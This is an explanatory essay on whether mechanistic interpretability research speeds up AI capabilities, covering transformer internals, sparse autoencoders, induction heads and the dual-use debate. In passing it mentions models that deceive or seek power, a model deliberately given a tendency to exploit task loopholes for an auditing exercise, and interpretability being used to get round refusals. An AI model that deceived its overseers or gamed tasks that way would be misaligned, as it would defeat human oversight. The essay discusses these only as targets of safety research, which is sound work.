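# Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Yield Capabilities Insights?

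## What the research studies and what would count as a capabilities insight

Mechanistic interpretability researchers reverse engineer trained neural networks, trying to translate the arithmetic inside a model into steps a person can follow. This is necessary because nobody writes the algorithm a network ends up using, and usually nobody knows what it is. Developers choose an architecture, some data and a training procedure, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Much of this work aims to make AI safer, since someone who can read a model's internal computation might catch deception or hidden faults that never show in its outputs. But understanding how a model works also helps people who want to build a better one. A capabilities insight is a finding that lets developers build a model that performs better, costs less to train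 or run, or shows skills it did not show before.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. For example, given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model predicts the token that follows the last one, "is".

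The model starts from an embedding, a long list of numbers that it has learned for that token. In many models a second vector, which encodes the token's position, goes on top. The sum is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of looking at the architecture at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer like this:

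$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream on arrival, Attn is the layer's attention and MLP its feed-forward part. Both parts only ever add. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that every component wrote along the way, so an analyst can ask how much a single component contributed. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which complicates the sum a little.)

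Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has learned matrices that turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For the token "is", the head multiplies its query $q$ with the key $k$ of each token so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\text{weights} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

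where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, passes the mixture through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream of "is". If "France" has most of the weight, information about France ends up at the position of "is". Queries and keys settle where a head copies from. Values and the output matrix settle what it copies, and *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of arithmetic in a two-layer transformer, follows the usual practice of analysing the two operations separately.

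The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative values to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Researchers attribute much of a model's factual recall to these layers, so they are a likely place for the model to get from "capital" and "France" to "Paris".

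After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Paris", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Training lowers the average loss, and developers compare the quality of base models by their average loss on unseen text.

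### Features and superposition

Reading such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts. A direction can run across many neurons, and how far the activity vector extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They also allow for features that are not straight lines, such as the circle in which models seem to represent the days of the week.

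Superposition is the leading explanation for the muddle. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for a great many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can store extra features in those directions if it can tolerate some interference, and it can tolerate interference if few features are active at once. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

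$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, which here removes small amounts of interference. As the researchers made the features rarer, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, arranging them in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Without the nonlinear step, a network can save far fewer dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a purely linear readout that must recover every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

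Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, may be desirable for capabilities because they let a model represent more concepts with limited compute. Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show how such a neuron can lower a model's loss. Suppose four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that either fires or doesn't. If it fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, although it makes the neuron harder to interpret. This example involves no superposition,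 so superposition cannot fully explain polysemantic neurons, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap, one needs a way to pull them apart. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. It rewrites each activity vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

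$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The $d_i$ are the directions, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rewritten version. It keeps the dictionary faithful to the data, but it would be useless alone because with more directions than neurons there are endless ways to rebuild the same vector. The right-hand term penalizes every unit of feature strength, so minimizing the total leaves nearly all features at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for that sparsity. Researchers usually fix each $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving all the strengths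 and doubling the length of all the directions. The penalty also pulls the strength of features below their true level, even when they are plainly present. Later variants avoid this, for instance by keeping only the $k$ strongest features and dropping the penalty on size.

Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activity vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. Many of that dictionary's features were far easier to describe than the transformer's neurons.

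The sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't reward features for being understandable to people or for matching how the model later uses its activity, so researchers have to check both separately. Training the autoencoder also leaves the original model unchanged. Any gain has to come from what somebody does with the dictionary afterwards.

### Circuits, and the state of the field

Researchers explain a model's behavior by working out how its features and components connect. A circuit is a group of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one pair of attention heads lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text (the second of the pair is called an induction head). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work in three steps: break the network into parts,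 form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers usually test a hypothesis by intervening on the network. They delete a head, or replace its output with the output it had on a different prompt, and see whether the model's answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. On a small enough problem, the resulting explanation can be quite complete. For example, researchers found that a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, which nobody had expected.

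Progress since then has been real but uneven. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights. A plain-language history on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes optimism in 2023, then two years of pessimism as different teams' feature maps of the same model disagreed and features with precise labels proved vague, and then a revival with newer tools. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, report that many behaviours still have no explanation and that some detailed methods take thousands of GPU-hours on a model of 9 billion weights, which makes them impractical for the largest models. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. One team's 2023 account of how small networks learn group operations needed correcting in 2024, and both versions needed correcting in 2025. Barez and colleagues also consider it largely untested whether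 understanding a model makes it safer, and report that a well-written prompt often controls a model better than tools that intervene on its internals.

A finding about how networks work can help a model designer even if the tool that produced it works poorly, though a tool that performs worse than prompting doesn't seem like an obvious source of stronger models.

### Four forms a capabilities insight can take

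An explanation of how a model adds numbers becomes a capabilities insight only when somebody uses it to build something, and the result should then be measurable.

The clearest case of a capabilities insight is a design change that lowers loss for the same training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers train two models with the same compute, one with the change and one without, and compare their loss on unseen text. They can also compare how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. If the old design needs 100 units and the new one needs 80, the change reduces the compute needed by a fifth.

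A finding can also reduce the time, memory or operations that a trained model needs per token while its loss or test scores stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's internal steps could show which parts of its computation can be skipped, and could improve distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

An insight could also help developers teach a model a new skill or elicit one, which means getting the model to use an ability it already has. The two are hard to tell apart because both raise test scores. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, mostly strengthens existing circuits. If so, much of what looks like new skill may be elicitation. Gains from interpretability should be compared with those from ordinary prompting and fine-tuning. Steering, which changes behaviour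 by adding or removing a feature while the model runs, can raise a score without helping a developer who could get the same increase with a better prompt.

Faster research is the hardest of the four to measure. If engineers can examine a model's internals and learn in a day why a training run went wrong, when trial and error would have taken a month, the gain is large, but it doesn't appear in any benchmark. Measuring it would require data on the researchers' time or the experiments saved, and companies seldom publish either.

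Reviewers of the field disagree on how to regard capability gains from interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues list more efficient architectures and better training among the benefits to hope for, while Bereska and Gavves count capability gains among the risks. Barez and colleagues call interpretability "dual-use" because attackers could exploit it, for example to get round a model's refusals. Their four classes of risk don't include faster AI development.

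### Three questions for any claimed gain

A claim that interpretability advanced capabilities needs good evidence about whether the idea came from mechanistic interpretability, whether the gain held in large models, and whether someone would have found it anyway.

Scale matters because much of the evidence comes from very small networks. A change that gives a two-layer model a missing mechanism may do nothing for a hundred-layer model, which may have learned that mechanism, or a substitute, without help. Convincing evidence therefore requires a comparison at or near the size of the models developers use.

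The last question is how much difference a finding made compared with what would have happened without it, which is its counterfactual contribution. Machine learning engineers try many changes and keep what works, often with no theory of why. If another team reached the same design that way six months later, interpretability brought it forward by six months, which is worth something but much less than the whole gain. The usual evidence is publication dates and earlier work, which can show that much of the credit belongs to far older research. For example, the sparse autoencoder descends from sparse coding, which researchers were applying to natural images in the 1990s to study the visual cortex.

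It is hard to establish whether an insight came from mechanistic interpretability, even when researchers say what inspired them, because the field has no firm boundary. Barez and colleagues give two criteria: the work must engage with a model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property in a model's activity, meets the second criterion only when someone uses the direction it found to change the model. These criteria are sensible but broad. An engineer who deletes a layer, sees that the loss hardly changes and ships the smaller model has intervened on the internals and learned something causal. Most people would call that pruning or debugging, and the engineer may have no idea what the layer did.

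The reviews also conflict over particular methods. Sharkey and colleagues say mechanistic interpretability could let researchers trace a model's outputs back to individual training examples and so choose better data. Barez and colleagues generally don't count this kind of tracing as mechanistic analysis, because it largely bypasses the computation in between. If such tracing made training cheaper, that would be a capabilities insight from interpretability under the first view but ordinary data engineering under the second.

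It seems more useful to ask how much an improvement depended on understanding the network's internals. The claim that interpretability led to the improvement is strong when researchers first explained a circuit and then derived a design from the explanation. It is weaker when they mention a known circuit as motivation for something they might have tried anyway. It is weakest when they only noticed an unusual value inside the network and removed its cause, as engineers did long before anyone used the term mechanistic interpretability.

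## Anthropic's position and the arguments over dual use

Anthropic trains frontier models and also publishes some of the best-known interpretability research, so it needs a view on whether the research speeds up the models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the company sorted its projects into three areas:

- Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task. Work that makes language models more efficient belongs here. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress.
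- Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.
- Alignment science checks whether models really are aligned and how well those training methods work. Anthropic puts mechanistic interpretability here, together with red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

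Anthropic sorts these projects by their purpose, though a finding can also be useful for something else. It does not rank its safety work by dual use, meaning usefulness for both safety and advancing capabilities. Because it separates interpretability from the methods that obviously improve products, one might infer that it considers interpretability among the least dual-use kinds of safety research, but this is only an inference. In the same document, Anthropic concedes that alignment capabilities methods are often economically valuable, and it still defends RLHF as safety research. A project can therefore count as safety research under this scheme and also make a model more commercially valuable.

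Some evidence also counts against the inference. When Anthropic posted the document on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the Stanford designers of Hyena, a new architecture, had credited interpretability research as an inspiration, and asked whether more of that research should stay private. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of the field, answered that the company does not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration. Interpretability research may usually pass that test, but Anthropic would have no reason to apply the test if it thought the research was harmless.

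Anthropic has nevertheless tried hard to spread the work. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company had released about 15 hours of lectures and some of its software with its first paper on transformers because it wanted other organisations to take up the research and build on it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, added that very few groups were reverse engineering language models, and that the work shouldn't depend on one team. But people who want to build stronger models can watch the same lectures. Daniela Amodei also described capabilities research as a central pillar of the company, with safety research wrapped around it like a helix, so Anthropic's interpretability researchers have colleagues who could use their findings.

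### Olah's 2019 argument

Olah had thought through the dual-use worry before Anthropic existed. In 2019 he led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up his opinions after long conversations with him. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) says that interpretability probably does speed up capabilities, but that Olah was willing to bet the good would outweigh the harm. Olah later called the write-up a pretty accurate description of his views.

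Machine learning researchers make most of their progress by trial and error. Neural architecture search automates this with a program that proposes and tests designs. Olah hoped for what he called deliberate design, in which researchers use their understanding of why a model works to improve it. His main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated search.

If interpretability can't help developers build more capable models, they will ignore it and it won't accelerate capabilities, though it will still be useful for auditing, which means checking a finished model for dangerous flaws. If it can help, capabilities will advance faster, but this will be because developers have begun to build models they understand, which Olah expected to help alignment a great deal. He also expected engineers to become less willing to accept models they don't understand. People who have only seen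 bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen someone calculate the loads, they would be alarmed by a bridge built without calculations.

In a comment of his own, Olah called existing methods "formidable competitors" and thought deliberate design was a long way behind them. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant returns well before it accelerated capabilities, and thought it had already brought some. He said he would be more cautious about this kind of argument if interpretability seemed to be accelerating capabilities at the current margin.

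His best example of a capabilities success up to that point was the work on checkerboard artifacts, which he had co-written in 2016. Image generators of the time often produced pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. They built each picture by enlarging a small grid in steps, using a layer called a deconvolution, in which every input point adds to a patch of output points. If each patch is three points wide and the patches start two points apart, they overlap unevenly, so the output points along a line alternately receive one and two contributions. In two dimensions the counts multiply, and neighbouring points receive one, two or four contributions, which produces the checkerboard. A network can in principle learn weights that cancel this out, but in practice this proved difficult. The remedy was to enlarge the grid by ordinary resizing and then apply a normal convolution, which treats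 all points alike.

Olah found it striking that this success improved traditional benchmarks less than it helped get models to do what their designers intended. Cleaner pictures still count as better performance, so I would not exclude the case for that reason.

But it is a poor example of mechanistic interpretability. The uneven overlap follows from the layer's arithmetic, so researchers can work it out without examining what a trained network has learned. If this was the best example available in 2019, Olah was right that reverse engineering had not yet contributed much to capabilities.

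His argument is weak because it assumes that deliberate design and trial and error are alternatives. Readers of the write-up objected that they combine easily. An engineer can take one clue from an interpretability paper, try twenty variations on it and keep the best. Progress is faster because the clue narrowed the search, but nobody understands the resulting model any better than the last one. A defender can reply that blind search will probably produce very capable models anyway, as evolution produced intelligence, so it is worth opening up routes that are easier to align, even if they get there sooner. That is a fair reply for a design that researchers understand as a whole, but it does little to justify one that came out of a slightly better-informed search.

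### Is commercial value a capabilities insight?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value being able to explain decisions. Some readers took this as a sign that earlier warnings about dual use were right.

Much of what Amodei had in mind wouldn't be a capabilities insight. He gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions. If interpretability produced acceptable explanations, a bank could buy a model it can't use today. Anthropic would earn money from this, but the model's loss, running costs and skills would be unchanged.

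Other uses are harder to classify. Amodei also says that customers avoid AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can put limits on its mistakes. Using interpretability to establish those limits wouldn't by itself improve the model, but if engineers use it to find and remove the cause of a mistake, the model performs better and the finding counts as a capabilities insight. Amodei's long-run hope is a "brain scan" that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Knowing those weaknesses would help developers decide what to train next.

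Revenue also has an indirect effect because it pays for computing power, but that is true of revenue from any source. Amodei is partly trying to persuade competitors, telling them to invest more in interpretability themselves if they don't want Anthropic to have this advantage. So the passage is good evidence that he expected interpretability to be worth money, but not that it had already improved a model.

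### The worry, step by step

The worry that interpretability research advances capabilities is justified only if the following happens at least some of the time. Researchers explain why some part of a transformer works, and the explanation suggests a design change that still helps in very large models and that nobody else would have found soon. Capabilities researchers then use the change before safety researchers get anything comparable out of the same finding.

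The whole chain probably won't hold for any single finding. If each of the five steps had a 60% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chain would hold about 8% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how both sides can feel confident. The risk looks remote to someone considering one paper, but someone considering a field that produces a hundred such findings would expect the chain to hold for about eight of them.

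Explanations of a model's internals often turn out to be mistaken, or to hold only in narrow conditions. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at their behaviour on arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns, but his explanation failed when he returned to the full range of training text, because the components he had identified were doing other things, often as their main function. He has also said that a bug in his own code led his team to misunderstand the induction heads in its two-layer models. An engineer who relied on either account would have been misled. Such errors are a good reason to expect that most findings won't improve capabilities, but some still could, because an engineer can get a useful idea from a wrong explanation and test whether the resulting change helps.

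A correct explanation of what a trained model has learned may not help anyone design a better one, because designers mostly need to know why an architecture works well. Olah thinks interpretability can still help. Researchers typically learn only whether an experiment made the loss go up or down, which is one or two bits of information, and they could learn far more by looking inside the model. But his own example is discouraging. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a cluster of neurons that detect curved 3D surfaces all form in one place, which suggested that adding neurons there would help the model handle curvature. While his team was considering this, someone else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other tweaks.

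Even a useful change may not work in larger models. Marius Hobbhahn's *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) discusses Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Hobbhahn thought there was some chance that others would build on this research to make models generalise sooner, and therefore learn faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work concerned him least, since it was specific to toy models and far from the frontier. Nanda seems right about grokking, but some mechanisms do appear in models of every size. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that induction heads exist in small and large models and operate in the same way. Even so, building in a mechanism that large models learn unaided is worthwhile only if doing so reduces the compute it needs or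 makes it more reliable.

Someone else might also have found the change anyway. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has argued that incidental capabilities progress from safety research is probably a small part of total progress, and that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that people would have developed it regardless. In ordinary cases the compute savings are small, which supports his view. A change that cuts training compute by a fifth, found six months early, saves a tenth of one year's compute. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats this defence as dangerous and argues that the harm is much higher than it appears. One problem is that every contributor can use the same defence, and many small accelerations add up. The compute calculation also leaves out later discoveries that arrive early because the first one did.

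Interpretability may make more difference to safety than to capabilities, even when one finding contributes to both, because engineers can more easily do without it. They can find a better architecture by trial and error without ever reading an interpretability paper, but a reliable test for hidden deception seems much harder to find that way.

Hobbhahn argues that interpretability favours defenders over attackers. He borrows the distinction from biosecurity, where developing vaccines against a whole family of viruses favours defenders, and making a virus more dangerous in order to study it favours attackers. If a tool made networks very easy to read, safety researchers could immediately act on what they saw, for instance by switching off a dangerous model, while capabilities researchers would still have to invent an improvement. He also considers interpretability roughly necessary for alignment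 but not for capabilities, because a developer can always try something and see whether the score rises.

But nobody has such a tool. The field mostly produces explanations of particular phenomena, and Hobbhahn himself says that understanding one phenomenon really well might give defenders almost no advantage. He says the dangerous situation is one where researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not well enough to know why it improved, a description that fits a lot of machine learning. Capabilities researchers can also test an idea against the loss, a measure everyone accepts, while safety researchers have no equivalent measure of safety.

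Demand from machine learning researchers could narrow the gap further. Around 2018 Olah asked a number of them at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to give them steps they could take to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could do this, but that it would also then help capabilities. This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants a large field with few side effects.

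### Whether the two uses rise together

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for findings that help safety alone. In his view, the better people understand a network, the better they can both align it and improve it, in rough proportion. He compares neural network theory to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for building reactors and a part for building bombs. Some insights may help one goal a little more than the other, but he doubts anyone could pick them out in advance.

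Bushnaq thinks alignment probably requires researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. People who could do that would know a great deal about what makes a language model work. Bushnaq sees little sign that current architectures, which engineers found largely by guesswork, are close to the best that today's hardware and data allow. He therefore expects understanding at that level to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements.

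Nanda also expects real understanding to be valuable for both capabilities and alignment, and expects the two to be fairly closely correlated. But he thinks interpretability is far better on balance than most capabilities work, and that alignment probably can't go well without it. He says that if interpretability stays as weak as it was in 2023, researchers should give up and do something else, so they may as well plan for success. He wants to know whether some lines of research advance capabilities much more than alignment. He is concerned about direct effects, citing induction heads as an example, but thinks worrying about every indirect effect is paralysing. He would still pursue some work that plainly helps both, such as using interpretability to improve RLHF, because it would teach researchers how to steer models.

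Interpretability research can be worth doing even if its safety and capabilities uses are correlated, as it would be if each unit of understanding brought three units of safety and one of capabilities. Bushnaq and Nanda disagree more about whether anyone can estimate that ratio before doing a project. Nanda's approach requires such estimates, which would let researchers choose their projects accordingly. If researchers can't make them, they have to be cautious later, when they decide whom to tell about their results. Bushnaq wants stronger norms of secrecy and trust between organisations, and Nate Soares would go further and close the research off from the wider world.

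### The track record

Other defenders argue from the track record. In a 2023 LessWrong exchange, one participant asked for a single example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance in which interpretability had been decisive, and said there had been "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning side effects on capabilities. The same person suggested that researchers measure a model's general abilities and its safety before and after an intervention to see which has changed.

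This test is sensible for a method that modifies a model, but it would miss the route that most concerns the critics, because publishing an explanation of a circuit doesn't change any model's scores. The effect comes months later, if somebody uses the explanation to design something new, and by then it is hard to say how much the explanation contributed. For example, the reply to the challenge named Hyena, whose designers cited Anthropic's work on induction heads. The citation shows that the designers knew the work and thought it worth crediting, but not that it was decisive.

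The public record is also incomplete in a way that favours the defenders. Companies have little reason to announce that an interpretability finding improved their latest model, and Anthropic says it generally keeps capabilities research to itself. Published examples would be scarce whether interpretability contributed nothing or made modest contributions that companies kept private. The scarcity does count against a large effect, because a technique that transformed language model design would probably have leaked or occurred to academics as well.

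Bushnaq agrees that interpretability had not meaningfully improved capabilities by 2023, but he attributes this to how poorly it explained networks. On his view, it would start to improve capabilities at about the time it became useful for safety. Olah's view implies that the safety benefits would come first for a period, so evidence of safety benefits without matching capability gains would support it.

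There is a little evidence of that kind. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The teams could also use other methods, so the exercise doesn't show that they needed interpretability to find the flaw.

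## Induction heads and the transformer changes that imitate them

Induction heads have the clearest link to architecture design of any circuit that interpretability researchers have explained. Elhage and colleagues found them in 2021 in two-layer transformers without feed-forward layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that they might explain most in-context learning in larger models. Several teams have since built part of the circuit directly into the transformer, some starting from this research and others reaching almost the same change without it.

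### The circuit on a short sentence

Suppose a model reads "Lena Ortiz called. Later, Lena" and has to predict the next token, with each word counting as one token. The training data never mentioned this Lena, so the only clue is that "Ortiz" followed "Lena" earlier in the text.

Two attention heads in different layers solve this together. The one in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends almost entirely to the position just before and copies information from it. At "Ortiz", it adds a record of "Lena" to the residual stream, which then holds information about both tokens.

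The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Lena", its query matches positions that record "Lena" as the previous token, so most of its attention goes to "Ortiz". The head's value matrix reads the token at that position rather than the record, so the head copies "Ortiz" into the stream of the second "Lena" and raises the score of "Ortiz" as the next token.

In symbols, let $e(x_j)$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $P$ be the matrix with which the previous-token head moves information into a separate set of directions. After the earlier layer, position $j$ holds

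$$h_j = e(x_j) + P\,e(x_{j-1})$$

The induction head's keys read only the second term, and its query at the current position $i$ reads $e(x_i)$. Leaving out everything else in the stream, the attention score is roughly proportional to

$$e(x_i)\cdot e(x_{j-1})$$

which is largest where the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token. The rule works for any pair of tokens. A table of common pairs could complete "Los" with "Angeles", but it would be no help with a stranger's surname.

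Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour with a different circuit. In that circuit, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the later head moves that position forward by one and attends there.

### Why one ordinary layer falls short

In a one-layer model, each key depends only on the token at its own position and on where that position is. The second "Lena" can attend to the first, but the value there contains only "Lena", because a token can't receive information from later tokens. The second "Lena" can also attend to "Ortiz", but its score for "Ortiz" would be the same if the text were "Marco Ortiz", because the key there doesn't contain the preceding name.

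This limits efficiency but doesn't make the task impossible. Allen-Zhu (2025) points out in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, that a one-layer transformer can gather most of the text into a single position and use the feed-forward layer to process it. In a test of copying 500 tokens, his one-layer model needed vectors of at least 128 numbers to do this, while a two-layer model managed with 16.

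### What Anthropic measured in 2022

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the preceding text to predict what comes next. People usually test it by putting a few worked examples of a task in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a broader and cruder measure, the drop in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They tracked it through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

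In every model with more than one layer, the drop in loss from early to late in the text grew abruptly during training. It went from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models formed no induction heads, showed no bump and never learned much from context.

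The fact that these things happened together doesn't show that one caused the others. The most serious alternative, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves, is that other circuits that need two layers might form at the same moment, and in large models those circuits might account for more of the in-context learning than induction heads do. They also trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

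Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which they ran a model with one attention head disabled. In small models without feed-forward layers, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing these heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers thought the results only suggested that induction heads were the main mechanism. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, which would have required much more computation, so the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models was correlational.

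Researchers also examined individual heads in the 40-layer model directly. One head that copied repeated random tokens also followed a text across English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another put about 65% of its attention in the right places in an invented classification puzzle. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but three or four hand-picked heads aren't enough to establish how much of a large model's ability depends on induction heads in general.

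The score has odd properties. It was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, because the large models gained nearly all their advantage in the first few tokens of a text, before the measurement starts. Removing most of the other heads raised the score, probably because a model with damaged general knowledge has more left to learn from the context.

Outside researchers confirmed the basic circuit but found it more complicated than described. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replaced the heads' attention in a two-layer model with idealised rules. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of what the previous-token head contributed. The simple induction rule recovered only about 65% of what the induction head contributed, and a further rule that matched two tokens in a row added 10%.

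The larger claim has needed more correction. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt ablated heads in 12 language models and found that performance on few-example prompts depended mainly, especially in the larger models, on function vector heads, which encode what the task is, rather than on induction heads. Many of those function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies measured different things, but it would now be a mistake to treat induction heads as *the* mechanism of in-context learning.

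### Smeared keys: a change made to test a hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time, so they changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. If the heads were responsible for in-context learning, it should then appear earlier, and in one-layer models too.

An induction head needs keys that depend on the preceding token. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ therefore mixes the key at each position with the key from the position before:

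$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a single learned number for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is close to 0, the position of "Ortiz" carries the key of "Lena" but keeps its own value. The second "Lena" can then attend to that position by matching "Lena" with "Lena", so one layer is enough.

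As predicted, one-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues reported detailed results only for those two sizes, and rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models. They used smeared keys to test an explanation and didn't propose them as a better way to build a language model.

Still, the paper gave a working formula that anyone could use to build an induction head with fewer components. It is less clear how much a developer would gain from it. Large models go through the abrupt change about 1 or 2% of the way into training, so if the only benefit were having induction heads from the start, it could save little more than that share of training. A larger gain would have to come from something else, such as freeing heads and layers for other work.

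### KV shifting attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, made that second argument in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024). "Our story begins with induction heads", they write, citing both Anthropic papers, and they remark that many people had analysed the circuit but few had used the analysis to modify the transformer.

They let each head mix the previous token into both its keys and its values:

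$$\hat{K} = \alpha_1 K + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{Shift}(K), \qquad \hat{V} = \beta_1 V + \beta_2\,\mathrm{Shift}(V)$$

Shift moves every row down by one position, so that each token receives its predecessor's key or value. The four weights can take any value, including negative ones. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, a head matches the previous token's key and copies the current token's value, as an induction head does. The keys are smeared keys, except that their weights are not restricted to between 0 and 1.

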